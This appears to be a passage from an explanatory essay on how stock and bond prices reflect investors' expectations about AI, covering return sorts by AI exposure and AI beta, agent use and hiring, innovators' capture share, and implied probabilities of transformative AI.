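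But competition may force firms to pass some of the savings on to customers, and the savings may take years to arrive. The table shows how much investors would have to expect AI to save on the extra exposed work, assuming an 8% discount rate and 3% annual wage growth.

| Part of the saving that shareholders keep | Saving starts now | Saving starts in five years |
|---|---|---|
| All | 4% | 5% |
| Half | 8% | 11% |
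| A fifth | 21% | 26% |

So the same 5% gain could mean that investors expected slightly cheaper office work, or that they expected AI to do a quarter of the exposed work and customers to get most of the benefit. Distinguishing between the two requires an estimate of the capture share. Like an abnormal return, the long-short return also measures only relative gains.

The gain could have come from better products or higher demand instead of lower wage costs. Sales help distinguish these explanations. The company in the example could save on wages without selling more, but if its profit margin stayed at 10%, it would need 5% more sales to earn 5% more profit. Dessaint (2025), in *Discussion of "Generative AI and Firm Values"*, notes that exposed companies later earned more, though perhaps not from higher revenue. Analysts raised their forecasts of these companies' earnings but not of their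 sales. The companies also advertised fewer jobs.

Eisfeldt and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by separating a job's core tasks from its supplemental ones. AI that can do the core tasks is more likely to replace the worker, while AI that helps with supplemental tasks leaves the worker more time for the core ones. They find that hiring and profits after ChatGPT's release are consistent with AI replacing workers.

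Companies that spend heavily on AI have nevertheless been hiring. Kharazian, Simon and Stevens (2026), in *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs*, linked payment records to workforce data for 21,559 US companies. The heaviest spenders on AI increased employment by roughly 10% after adopting it, and entry-level employment by 12%. Light spenders saw no significant change. This doesn't show that AI creates jobs, because companies that are about to grow may simply buy more software of every kind. But it is a reason not to treat a high exposure score as a forecast of layoffs.

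### When AI can also do what the company sells

Cheaper labour helps a company's rivals as much as the company itself, and it may let customers do the work themselves. Suppose a software company has revenue of $100 million, pays its programmers $20 million, has other costs of $50 million and earns $30 million. If AI halves the cost of programming, profit rises to $40 million. If new competitors can also copy the product cheaply and force a 20% price cut, profit falls to $20 million, even though the company's workforce exposure is the same in both cases.

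Investors seem to have moved from seeing AI as a way for exposed companies to save on labor to seeing it as a threat to what those companies sell. In the two weeks after ChatGPT's release, publishing companies, which include software publishers in the US industry classification, gained, as did information and computing companies. By February 2026, software shares had slumped. IBM had the highest workforce exposure of the largest US companies in the 2023 study, which noted that IBM had just said it would stop hiring for 7,800 jobs that AI could do. That looked like a saving, but IBM's shares sank in February 2026 because Anthropic's COBOL announcement made AI look like a threat to the work IBM sells to banks.

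Green, Li and Papanikolaou (2026) sorted companies by their products instead. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues, 2026) found that companies whose products are easier to deliver digitally did worse around the launch of Anthropic's Cowork plug-ins.

The return on a portfolio of firms sorted only by workforce exposure reflects both expected savings and expected losses of business. A return near zero could mean that investors expect AI to change little, or that they expect large savings and large losses that offset each other.

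### The productivity of software engineers

*The Macroeconomic Effect of AI* (Blumenfeld, Hazell and colleagues, 2026) focuses on one occupation, software engineering. It uses the way companies' shares move with an index of AI shares to infer how much investors expect AI to raise engineers' productivity.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how such an inference can work. Suppose that whenever the AI index rises 10%, companies with many software engineers gain 0.6% more than similar companies with few. Suppose also that the present value of the extra engineers' future pay is 20% of those companies' market value. The extra 0.6% gain then equals 3% of that pay, so investors have raised their estimate of the engineers' productivity by about 3%. If the index has doubled, which takes about seven rises of 10%, the total expected productivity gain is about 21%.

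The last step assumes the whole rise in the index came from news about AI's usefulness. A fall in the discount rate would also raise the index, along with the shares of many companies that employ engineers.

An even stronger assumption is that these companies' shares move with the AI index only because their engineers will become more productive, and that shareholders will keep the benefit. If the same news also lowers the companies' value by 0.4% by bringing new competition, higher productivity must add 1.0% to produce a net gain of 0.6%, and the 3% estimate becomes 5%. In a month like February 2026, when better AI tools pushed down software shares, the calculation could imply that AI makes engineers less productive. Excluding companies that sell software, and comparing banks or retailers that have large engineering teams with those that have small ones, would reduce this problem.

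For comparison, *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* followed the actual work of more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub. With three generations of AI tools, from autocomplete to autonomous agents, the number of code changes they submitted rose by 180%, but the number of projects rose by only 50% and releases by 30%. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) found one reason in data from 718 companies. People have to review the code that agents write, and reviewers now take longer and send more of it back for changes.

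Shareholders benefit from software that a company can use or sell, so a productivity gain inferred from share prices should be closer to the 30% than to the 180%. The effect of AI also depends on an engineer's seniority. Ye (2025) found that GitHub Copilot made senior developers more productive at coding, while juniors moved towards more creative projects.

### Agents and hiring

Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues test whether share prices can predict which companies will hire less. They measure the use of AI agents by the number of tokens processed on OpenRouter in responses that end with the model calling an outside tool, such as a database. Their "agentic beta" estimates how strongly each company's weekly share return moves with growth in that use over 26 weeks, after allowing for the market. Shares in a company with a high agentic beta tend to do well in weeks when the use of agents grows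 quickly.

They matched these betas to 34.8 million US job advertisements from 1,784 listed companies. Companies with an agentic beta one standard deviation higher had 2.11% lower growth in job advertisements over the next six months and 3.20% lower growth over nine months. Both results are significant at the 1% level. Investors apparently favoured companies that would soon need fewer new workers.

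A company's prospects could affect both its share price and its hiring, so the study also compares hiring before and after the release of Anthropic's Claude Code 2.0 in September 2025. Before the release, hiring did not differ significantly between companies with high and low agentic betas. Over the following six months, companies with a beta one standard deviation higher had 4.73% lower growth in job advertisements.

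| Type of job advertisement | Change in growth over six months, per standard deviation of agentic beta |
|---|---|
| All | −4.73% |
| Non-senior jobs | −4.54% |
| Jobs requiring under six years of experience | −4.87% |
| Jobs that don't mention using AI tools | −5.23% |
| Senior jobs | not significant |

If agents were replacing junior workers, one would expect this pattern. However, advertised wages did not fall, and the study counts job advertisements, not people employed. It also compares companies with each other, so it can't show how much agents reduced hiring in the whole economy.

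The betas used in the event study are rough estimates. Agents made up under 10% of OpenRouter's traffic in September 2025, compared with 77% a year later. The number of agent tokens fell by almost half between May and June 2025, so a few heavy users may have driven much of the weekly growth. Random errors in the betas would normally make a real link with hiring look weaker than it is. A stronger reason for doubt is the assumption that high-beta and low-beta companies would otherwise have hired at the same pace, since six months of other news could have affected them differently.

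Task scores predicted job advertisements much less accurately once the study controlled for companies' other characteristics. In their earlier study, Borri and colleagues found that task scores also explain less than 2% of the variation across occupations in AI exposure inferred from share prices. Share prices may reflect things that a list of tasks leaves out, such as whether a company will adopt AI and whether customers will still need the company.

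## Firms sorted by how their shares move with AI use and AI news

Economists can also measure a company's AI exposure without a list of tasks, by using its AI beta, which is how strongly its shares move with growth in AI use. The AI beta is like the agentic beta but covers every kind of AI use. They sort companies by AI beta and compare the companies' later returns.

### Estimating an AI beta

Borri and colleagues used records of 380 trillion tokens that passed through OpenRouter between January 2024 and April 2026. For each week they calculated the growth in tokens, in customers' spending and in the number of active users. They combined the three into a single AI factor, choosing the weights that captured as much of the series' shared movement as possible. For each company, they then ran a regression on the latest 13 weeks:

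Share's return = α + β_AI × AI factor + β_market × market return + error

Suppose a share has an AI beta of 2% per standard deviation of the factor. In a week when AI use grows one standard deviation faster than usual, the share should return about 2% more than expected from the market's movement alone. The same news can raise both AI use and share prices, so the two can move together even if investors don't watch OpenRouter.

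OpenRouter handles only about 1.4% to 2% of the world's AI use. It processed about 100 trillion tokens a month in May 2026, and Borri and colleagues put the world total at 5 to 7 quadrillion a month. Its data probably aren't representative, because they leave out people who use ChatGPT directly and companies that buy from a developer. Programming and technology also make up 63% of the tokens whose subject is known.

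OpenRouter's weekly traffic also grew almost 1,400-fold over the period. A jump in the factor could mean that people used more AI or that programmers moved their existing use to OpenRouter. If this switching is unrelated to share prices, it should weaken any link between the factor and returns rather than create a false one.

### The gap in returns

Each week from March 2024 to March 2026, Borri and colleagues sorted about 3,400 US companies into fifths by AI beta and measured their returns over the following week, giving larger companies more weight. On average, the least exposed fifth returned 0.16 percentage points a week less than the safe interest rate and the most exposed fifth returned 0.44 points more, a gap of 0.604 points.

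The main estimate of the gap has changed between versions. Yale University's July press release, *Analysis of 380 trillion AI tokens* (2026), gave it as 0.64% a week. The revision is small compared with the uncertainty, since the September version's 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24% to 0.97%.

The next table shows how the gap changes with the method. The t-statistic is the gap divided by its standard error, and economists usually want it to be about two or more.

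| Version of the test | Gap per week | t-statistic |
|---|---|---|
| Main test | 0.60% | 2.85 |
| Adjusted for five standard return factors and momentum | 0.53% | 2.44 |
| Betas measured relative to the company's industry | 0.54% | 2.87 |
| Betas that allow for high-technology shares | 0.49% | 2.50 |
| Betas that allow for funds holding AI and robotics shares | 0.53% | 2.58 |
| Betas that allow for chip shares | 0.35% | 1.75 |
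| Every company given equal weight | 0.29% | 1.89 |
| Weeks with a major release by a frontier developer left out | 0.34% | 2.15 |

A rise in technology shares therefore doesn't fully explain the gap, but chipmakers may account for a good part of it. With both the chip control and the adjustment for return factors, the gap falls to 0.26% and is no longer statistically significant. The equal-weighted result is also no longer significant after the factor adjustment, so the evidence comes mainly from larger companies.

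After that adjustment, the least exposed fifth returned 0.31 percentage points a week less than expected, and the most exposed fifth returned 0.22 points more. More than half of the gap therefore came from the least exposed fifth, whose shares tend to fall when AI use grows.

The betas are rough estimates. If a share moves randomly by 5% in a typical week, a 13-week regression will miss its true AI beta by typically about 1.4 percentage points. Shares in the two extreme fifths moved by about 8% a week, which raises the typical error to 2.3 points. Those groups had average betas of −3.4% and +2.9%, so much of the measured difference between them is probably noise. When Borri and colleagues pulled the estimates towards the average to allow for this noise, the gap fell to 0.46%.

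### Types of use and countries

The gap is larger when the factor tracks heavy users and closed models.

| AI use in the factor | Gap per week | AI use in the factor | Gap per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed models | 0.52% | Open-weight models | 0.23% |
| Established paying accounts | 0.45% | New accounts | 0.19% |
| Experienced users | 0.54% | Other users | 0.32% |
| Long prompts | 0.48% | Short prompts | 0.30% |

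Borri and colleagues conclude that share prices respond mainly to intensive use of the best models. The pattern is plausible, but each of the first two figures has a standard error of about 0.2 points, so the 0.29-point difference between closed and open models could easily be due to chance. The four comparisons also cover the same weeks and many of the same users, so they aren't independent tests.

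The results for AI agents don't fit the conclusion well. Agents are among the most intensive uses of AI, yet sorting companies by their sensitivity to agent use gives a gap of only 0.02% a week, compared with 0.46% for all other use. Yale University described early evidence that exposure to agents was starting to matter for share values, but the September figures provide little support for this. Agent use was tiny in 2024, so the test may have too little data.

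With companies weighted equally, the gap averaged 0.29% a week in the United States, 0.10% in other developed countries and 0.05% in emerging ones, where it was not statistically significant. In mainland China the most exposed shares did slightly worse than the least exposed, even when Borri and colleagues measured AI use from Chinese customers only. They suggest that the gap is larger where companies and investors are closer to the most advanced AI, but the difference between developed and emerging countries could be due to chance.

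### Model releases

The most exposed shares beat the least exposed by 1.7% in the six-trading-day windows surrounding 29 major releases by Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Adjusting for standard return factors cuts the gain to 0.9%, with a t-statistic of 1.80. For releases by other developers, the gain was 1.0%, which almost disappears after the same adjustment.

Weeks with a frontier release produced more than half of the total return gap, though they made up only about a quarter of the sample. By the calendar in Borri and colleagues' paper, about 26 of the 108 weeks contained a release. If the gap averaged 0.34% in the other 82 weeks, it must have averaged about 1.4% in those 26. The other weeks produced the rest, so Borri and colleagues are right that an important part of the gap builds up outside release weeks.

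### Companies and occupations

AppLovin, which helps app developers advertise, had the highest average beta in the S&P 500, and the vaccine maker Moderna had the lowest. The data-storage company Western Digital was near the top, while the chipmaker AMD was near the bottom. Among ten broad industries, retail had the highest beta and health had the lowest. High technology's beta was close to zero.

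A share can fall for months and still have a positive AI beta, because beta compares its returns in weeks of faster and slower growth in AI use. During the software sell-off in the last quarter of the sample, software shares returned about one percentage point more in weeks when AI use grew one standard deviation faster than usual. A positive beta therefore doesn't mean that investors expect a company to gain from AI overall.

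Borri and colleagues also used the betas to infer which kinds of work investors expect AI to favour. They averaged the betas of companies in each industry, scored each occupation based on the industries that employ it, and compared these scores with ratings of what each occupation involves. An occupation with one standard deviation more interactive work, such as persuading or teaching, scored 0.16 standard deviations higher, while one with a standard deviation more analytical work scored 0.17 lower.

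Aleh Tsyvinski, one of the economists, told Yale University that interactive skills will be rewarded and analytical skills penalised. The evidence doesn't establish this. A laboratory scientist's score comes largely from the shares of health companies, which could do badly in weeks of fast AI growth for reasons unrelated to scientists. Shareholders and workers can also have opposite interests. If AI lets a retailer sell more with fewer salespeople, its shares rise and some salespeople lose their jobs. The ratings of tasks and skills also explain only 2% to 11% of the variation in occupations' scores.

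### Betas to news about AI risks

The same method works with news in place of AI use. Shen collected 7,787 *Wall Street Journal* articles from 2016 to 2025 that contained both a term for AI and a term for risk. Shen used a statistical model to group their vocabulary into 18 topics and kept the 14 that concerned AI risks. Shen matched these topics to a published classification of AI risks by comparing the meaning of their words. This produced four daily series: privacy and security, misinformation, malicious use, and social and environmental harm.

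For each series, Shen estimated how strongly every US share reacted to unexpected amounts of coverage, then sorted the shares by that reaction each month. Only the misinformation series was reliably linked to later returns. After adjustment for standard return factors, the shares that reacted most positively to it returned 0.49% to 0.57% a month more than those that reacted most negatively. Without the adjustment, the gap was 0.43% a month and not statistically significant.

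The misinformation series measures coverage of AI politics and has little to do with false information. It draws on a single topic, which covers elections, government policy, AI regulation and online platforms. It peaked around events such as the passage of the European Union's AI Act and American executive orders on AI. Shen assigned 36% of this topic to misinformation, 30% to malicious use and 34% to social and environmental harm, so the misinformation series is just 36% of the topic's daily coverage. Multiplying a series by 0.36 doesn't change how companies rank by their sensitivity to it, so the result would be the same if the series had a different name.

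Shen recognises the link with policy and reads heavy coverage as a sign that the rules for AI are becoming clearer. Companies that do well when rules become clearer do badly when they become murkier, so investors would want extra return for holding them. The companies with high betas were expanding faster, which supports this reading because policy uncertainty tends to discourage investment. But newspapers also write more about AI policy when politicians are fighting over an unclear law, so the number of articles can't show whether the rules are becoming clearer.

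The difference in beta between the top and bottom groups also shrank by about 95% when Shen estimated the betas again in the month after sorting. It is hard to see why investors would demand about 6% a year for a difference in exposure that had almost vanished by the time they held the shares. In a separate set of regressions, the link between betas and returns was statistically significant in all 30 versions, including those with betas estimated over a full year, so it doesn't depend on one method. But the link also appears in data from before ChatGPT's release, which makes it weak evidence about the profits investors expect from recent AI.

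### Pay for risk or good surprises

A share's return is the return investors required plus any surprise. Suppose AI shares gain 20% in a year while other shares gain 8%. Any of three causes would produce the 20% gain.

| Cause of the 20% return | Expected return next year |
|---|---|
| Investors required 20% because the shares are risky | 20% |
| Investors required 8%, then raised their profit forecasts by 11% | 8% |
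| Investors required 8%, then became content with 7.6% | 7.6% |

The last row uses a share with expected growth of 4% a year, whose price rises by 11% when the required return falls by 0.4 percentage points. AI shares should keep outperforming if the past gap in returns was compensation for risk, but should stop if it came from good surprises. In that second case, they will underperform if investors have become too optimistic.

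Borri and colleagues call the gap a premium but accept that either explanation could be right. At about 31% a year, the gap is probably too large to be mostly compensation for risk. The long-short portfolio's returns had a yearly standard deviation of about 16%, similar to the whole stock market's, yet investors accept an equity premium of around 5% for holding the market. To demand 31% for a similar amount of risk, they would have to dislike AI risk about six times as much as ordinary market risk.

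The surprises, by contrast, could have been small. The average betas of the two extreme groups differ by 6.2% per standard deviation of the AI factor, so AI use had to beat expectations by only a tenth of a standard deviation each week to produce the whole gap. That is very roughly 1.5 percentage points of weekly growth in tokens. OpenRouter's traffic grew by about 6% a week on average, so investors would only have had to keep expecting 4.5%. If half of the difference in betas is noise, they would have had to expect 3%.

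Two years is a long time to keep making the same mistake, but analysts' forecasts of hyperscalers' investment have also been far too low.

The concentration of gains in release weeks also suggests that they came from surprises. But they could partly or wholly be compensation for risk, because owners of AI shares bear the most risk when a new model comes out. Gains in other weeks could come from surprises too, since investors learn about AI from earnings reports and spending plans as well.

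More statistical tests on the same two years can't resolve this. With a t-statistic of 2.85, the gap is unlikely to come from random weekly movements that cancel out over time. But it could still reflect a boom in which most of the surprises were good, because the sample contains only one boom and no long period of disappointment. If the true extra return for bearing AI risk were 5% a year, it would take nearly 40 years of returns this volatile to distinguish it from zero. Shen had almost nine years of monthly returns, and an unadjusted gap of about 5% a year could still have been due to chance.

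Martin and Wagner's formula estimates expected returns from option prices, so it doesn't need a long history of returns. It gives more volatile shares a higher expected return. Shares in the most exposed fifth were slightly less volatile than those in the least exposed fifth, with weekly standard deviations of 7.8% and 8.7%. If option-implied volatilities differed by the same amount, the formula would give the most exposed shares an expected return about four percentage points a year lower. This calculation is rough because it uses past volatility and weights small and large companies equally, but it gives no sign that investors were demanding an extra 31% a year to hold the shares most exposed to AI.

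## From prices to a probability of transformative AI

Some writers try to infer the chance that AI will transform the economy directly from share prices. In *What does the stock market tell us about AI timelines?*, an essay written before ChatGPT, Baumann considered the claim that superintelligent AI had a 10% chance of arriving within ten years. Baumann reasoned that if investors had believed this, shares in the leading AI companies should have soared. Alphabet's shares had only kept pace with other technology shares, so Baumann concluded that investors had rejected the claim.

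The argument needs five premises:

1. Transformative AI would multiply the profits of listed AI companies.
2. Shareholders would receive those profits.
3. Investors would still value the money.
4. Enough investors have considered the possibility and can trade on it.
5. Share prices are below the level that a substantial chance of transformative AI would justify.

### The share of value that companies keep

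An AI that did every economically useful task better than people would create value equal to a large part of world output, which Baumann put at about $78 trillion a year. If one company kept 5% of that as profit, it would earn $3.9 trillion a year. Valued at 20 times profit, the company would be worth $78 trillion, 13 times Nvidia's peak value.

The 5% is a guess at the capture share, and history suggests a lower figure. Nordhaus (2004), in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*, estimated how much innovators kept of the value they created in the United States from 1948 to 2001. He compared productivity growth with profit margins and found that innovators kept about 7% of the gain at first. Suppose an invention cuts the cost of a product from $10 to $8. The inventor then charges $8.14 and keeps 14 cents, while customers save $1.86. As rivals copy the invention, the inventor's part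 shrinks by about 20% a year, but the gain to society continues. A simple formula for the capture share over the whole life of an innovation is

Capture share = a × (r − g) / (r − g + d)

Here a is the share kept at first, d is the yearly rate at which that share shrinks, r is the discount rate and g is the economy's growth rate. With Nordhaus's values of 7%, 20%, 10% and 3%, the result is 1.8%. Nordhaus himself calculated 2.2%, with a range from 1.3% to 3.3%. He could not estimate from the data how fast profits shrink, so he took the 20% from other research, including studies of how long companies keep renewing patents.

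Nordhaus counts only profit above the normal return on investment. This measure suits a study of share prices, because a company that raises $100 billion from investors and earns only the return they require becomes worth $100 billion more without making its existing shareholders richer.

He also applied the estimate to the dot-com boom. Computer, software and communications companies gained nearly $5.8 trillion in value from 1995 to 2000. To justify that gain, they would have had to keep most of the value they created (the paper gives both 50% and 90%). If they kept 7%, faster innovation justified a gain of only $410 billion.

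The same reasoning weakens the claim that AI share prices are too low for investors to be expecting transformative AI. Suppose AI immediately adds $60 trillion a year to world output, about half of today's level, and the gain then grows by 3% a year. At a 10% discount rate, the gain has a present value of about $860 trillion.

| Capture share | Value added to AI companies |
|---|---|
| 2.2% | $19tn |
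| 5% | $43tn |
| 10% | $86tn |
| 30% | $257tn |

AI-related companies had already gained about $27 trillion in market value by July 2026. If they keep only the share of the value they create that innovators usually have, that gain is larger than even a certain and immediate transformation would justify. Prices look low only if AI companies keep a considerably larger share.

AI developers might keep a larger share of the gains than Nordhaus's figure, which is an average. According to NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?* (2004), companies with well-defined products and strong patents, such as drug makers, may keep a large fraction. AI developers need enormous data centres, which keeps most newcomers out. If developers kept 50% at first and lost 5% of that a year, their capture share would be 29%. But Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third in the world at a lower price than OpenAI's model, so imitation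 seems to be fast. Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, thinks competition between OpenAI and Anthropic could leave them "kind of like Uber and Lyft", which earn money but much less than Google or Apple (Roytburg 2026, *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*).

### Which companies would profit, and who would own the profits

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish pointed out in *Against using stock prices to forecast AI timelines* (2023) that the company that builds transformative AI might not be publicly traded. If investors had expected OpenAI to build it within a year, no share index would have included OpenAI's gain in value. This objection is weaker now that Anthropic has gone public, raising a record $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026), but OpenAI is still private.

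Matthew Barnett, whose use of chip shares the post had criticised, replied that most chipmakers are publicly traded, are hard to displace and benefit from demand for computing no matter who builds the best model. He suggested comparing their shares with the rest of the market, which removes most of the effect of interest rates. Nvidia's value has since grown roughly eightfold from about $400 billion, so chip shares did respond strongly to AI.

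However, today's leading companies may not keep their lead. An AI that can do all skilled office work can also help Nvidia's rivals design chips. Investors already seem to distinguish AI's progress from Nvidia's prospects. On the first trading day after OpenAI released its Astra model in September 2026, CoreWeave, a cloud company closely tied to OpenAI, rose 15%, while Nvidia fell 2%. Gil Luria, an analyst quoted by Roytburg, explained that traders often sell Nvidia to buy such shares.

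Governments may also claim the profits. Chow and his co-authors think it very plausible that a state would try to nationalise a company with truly transformative AI. Companies might also give up some profit voluntarily. OpenAI did this by capping its investors' returns, though it has since dropped the cap.

Baumann replied to this kind of objection that it lowers expected profits somewhat, but not by orders of magnitude, since nobody can be confident that a government would take over. That is fair for any one obstacle, but the effects of several obstacles multiply. Suppose there is an even chance that a government takes the profits and an even chance that an unlisted company wins, and that competition halves the winner's margin. The $78 trillion company is then worth about $10 trillion on average, and a 10% chance of transformation adds only $1 trillion to its value today, before discounting.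 Nvidia's value rose by about that much on the day its board reinstated Jensen Huang.

### Whether investors would want the money

Chow and colleagues' main objection is that AI might not remain under human control. If it killed everyone, AI shares would be worthless along with everything else, so investors who expected this would have no reason to pay more for them. *No the EMH does not imply that markets have long AGI* extends the point to good outcomes. A bet on early transformation ties up an investor's money until the investor is either dead or so rich that the winnings hardly matter. A shrewd investor who expects AI soon would therefore spend more now instead of betting. (EMH stands for the efficient-market hypothesis, the idea that prices already reflect the available information. AGI is artificial general intelligence, or AI that can match people at most mental work.)

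But investors don't have to hold the shares until transformative AI arrives. If they think others will become convinced in 2028 that it is coming, they can buy now and sell then, while money is still useful. This strategy fails only if the transformation comes too suddenly for others to change their minds first.

Some people would even value money more if AI arrived soon, including households that buy AI shares as insurance against losing income. Another participant in the discussion with Barnett gave the example of donors who want to influence how AI develops, because their money could do more good if AI arrived soon. These donors probably own too little of the market to affect prices much.

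### Whether investors have thought about it

Baumann notes that betting on AI is easy because anyone can buy the shares. Being right would be very profitable, so some investors have presumably studied the question carefully.

A reader of Chow and colleagues' post pointed out that fund managers earn more if they pick shares that beat others, so relative share prices should be fairly accurate. But nobody pays them to work out whether the world has a 1% or a 10% chance of ending so that their clients can decide how much to save. Investors could therefore be well informed about which companies sell the most chips, yet have no considered view on whether AI will transform the economy in the 2030s. Even their record on chip demand is not very good, since analysts have repeatedly underestimated hyperscalers' spending.

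### Whether prices are too low

Baumann's evidence came from Alphabet, which had bought the AI company DeepMind in 2014. Alphabet's shares had roughly doubled since then, but so had the NASDAQ 100. When DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go in 2016, Alphabet rose about 4% and the NASDAQ about 2%. If superintelligent AI would add ten times Alphabet's price at the time, the extra 2% implies investors raised the probability of superintelligent AI by only 0.2 percentage points. But they may have expected AlphaGo to win, or doubted that Go mattered.

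AI shares have beaten the market by a wide margin since then, but Nvidia's price still gives little sign that investors expect its profits to soar. Its shares were at a record high on October 6, 2026, but their price-to-earnings ratio was near a multi-year low, according to Deccan Chronicle. The shares have since fallen to 13 times current profit. If investors thought transformative AI was likely to multiply Nvidia's profit within five years, they should pay far more.

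For the AI sector as a whole, the answer depends on the capture share. Another reader of Chow and colleagues' post pointed out that nobody can observe what Nvidia would be worth if investors were sure that AGI was not coming, so an analyst has to assume a baseline to compare with the actual price.

### A probability from two scenarios

Suppose a company will be worth S in T years if transformative AI arrives and B if it doesn't, including any cash it pays out on the way. If p is the probability of transformative AI, the company's expected value is pS + (1 − p)B. For investors to earn a yearly return of r on today's market value V, this must equal V(1 + r)^T. Solving for p gives

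p = (V(1 + r)^T − B) / (S − B)

If a company is worth $5 trillion and investors require a return of 10% a year, its expected value in five years must be $8.05 trillion. If it would then be worth $30 trillion with transformative AI and $6 trillion without, the implied probability of transformative AI is (8.05 − 6) / (30 − 6), or 8.5%.

| Assumption changed | Probability |
|---|---|
| None | 8.5% |
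| S = $15tn | 23% |
| S = $60tn | 3.8% |
| B = $7.5tn | 2.5% |
| B = $4tn | 16% |
| r = 8% | 5.6% |
| r = 12% | 12% |
| V = $6tn | 15% |
| V = $4tn | 1.8% |

The more valuable an analyst thinks transformation would make the company, the lower the probability they will infer from the same price. If the payoff is larger but the price is unchanged, investors must think the payoff is less likely.

The value without transformation matters at least as much, and it depends on ordinary business questions such as margins and competition. Raising it from $6 trillion to $7.5 trillion cuts the implied probability by more than two thirds. At $8.05 trillion the probability is zero, because ordinary success is enough to justify the whole price.

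Nvidia's recent fall shows how fragile such estimates are. With the starting assumptions, the October value of about $6 trillion implies a 15% chance of transformative AI. The November value of about $3 trillion implies a negative probability, which is impossible, so the $6 trillion baseline must be too high for the November price. At the early December value of $3.4 trillion, a baseline of $5 trillion implies a 1.9% chance and a baseline of $4 trillion implies 5.7%.

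### One discount rate for two very different worlds

The formula also discounts both scenarios at the same rate, as if a dollar were worth the same to investors in each. The result is a real-world probability only if that rate is right for both. Replacing the 10% rate with a risk-free rate of 5% gives a risk-neutral probability, which is 1.6% under the starting assumptions.

Suppose the 10% rate is right for a world without transformative AI, but investors would be richer in a world with it and value a dollar less. We then have to multiply the $30 trillion by the value of a dollar in the world with transformative AI relative to its value in the world without it.

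| Investors' consumption if AI transforms the economy, relative to the other scenario | Relative value of a dollar (risk aversion of two) | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 25% lower | 1.78 | 4.3% |
| The same | 1.00 | 8.5% |
| 50% higher | 0.44 | 28% |
| 90% higher | 0.28 | 89% |

The same share price is consistent with a 4% chance of transformation or an 89% chance. If transformation doubled investors' consumption, a dollar would be worth a quarter as much to them, and the $30 trillion would count as only $7.5 trillion. That is less than the required $8.05 trillion, so the price would be too high even if investors were certain of transformation. A low price is therefore poor evidence against a transformation that makes investors much richer.

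Adding a third scenario, in which AI causes a catastrophe and the shares become worthless, also raises the estimate. If catastrophe has a 10% chance and the required return stays at 10%, the probability of the good transformation has to be 11% instead of 8.5%. The total probability of transformative AI is then 21%, because Andrews and Farboodi's definition includes existential risk.

### Late transformation, or profit without it

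Investors could think transformative AI is very likely but far off. At a 10% discount rate, a dollar due in 20 years is worth about a quarter as much today as a dollar due in five. A 42% chance of a payoff in 2046 therefore adds as much to a share price as a 10% chance of the same payoff in 2031. If the payoff grew by 4% a year between 2031 and 2046, a 23% chance of the larger payoff in 2046 would add the same amount.

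Investors could also expect large profits and no transformation. The $15 trillion in the table could be the value of a very successful chip company. At 20 times profit, that company would earn $750 billion a year, less than 1% of world output. A 23% chance of this would explain the $5 trillion price even if investors saw no chance of transformative AI.

Long-term real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, can help separate these cases.

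| What investors expect | AI shares relative to other shares | Real yields on government bonds |
|---|---|---|
| Transformation soon, with widely shared gains | High if AI companies keep much of the value | High at most maturities |
| Transformation soon, with gains going to few people | High if those people own AI shares | Could be low |
| Transformation in the 2040s | Only slightly high | High only for the longest bonds |
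| Large AI profits without transformation | High | Little changed |

In *AGI and the EMH* (2023), a companion essay to their post on share prices, Chow and colleagues argued that real interest rates would rise if people expected either aligned or unaligned AI soon, because people who expect to be rich or dead have little reason to save. Real yields on 30- to 50-year bonds were low, so they concluded that either transformative AI was decades away or investors were badly mistaken.

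Real rates now support that view less strongly, having risen by three to four percentage points since 2021, according to Roytburg. By Halperin's rule of thumb, each extra point of growth adds about one point to real rates, so growth of 10% a year would mean real rates near 10%. They are far below that, and Halperin attributes part of the rise to hyperscalers' investment. He also interprets the fall in bond yields around model releases as a sign of disappointment, though narrowly shared gains or safer government debt could explain it too.

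Comparing bonds of different maturities gives some information about when investors expect transformative AI, even decades ahead. Share prices and listed options can't show timing that far out. If investors were certain that AI would raise real interest rates by five points from 2046 to 2056, the yield on a 30-year zero-coupon bond would be about 1.7 points higher today, and the 20-year yield would not change. With a 20% risk-neutral chance of that rise, the 30-year yield would be only 0.27 points higher. Government borrowing or demand from pension funds can easily move long-term yields by that much, so investors could take a late transformation quite seriously without bond prices clearly showing it.
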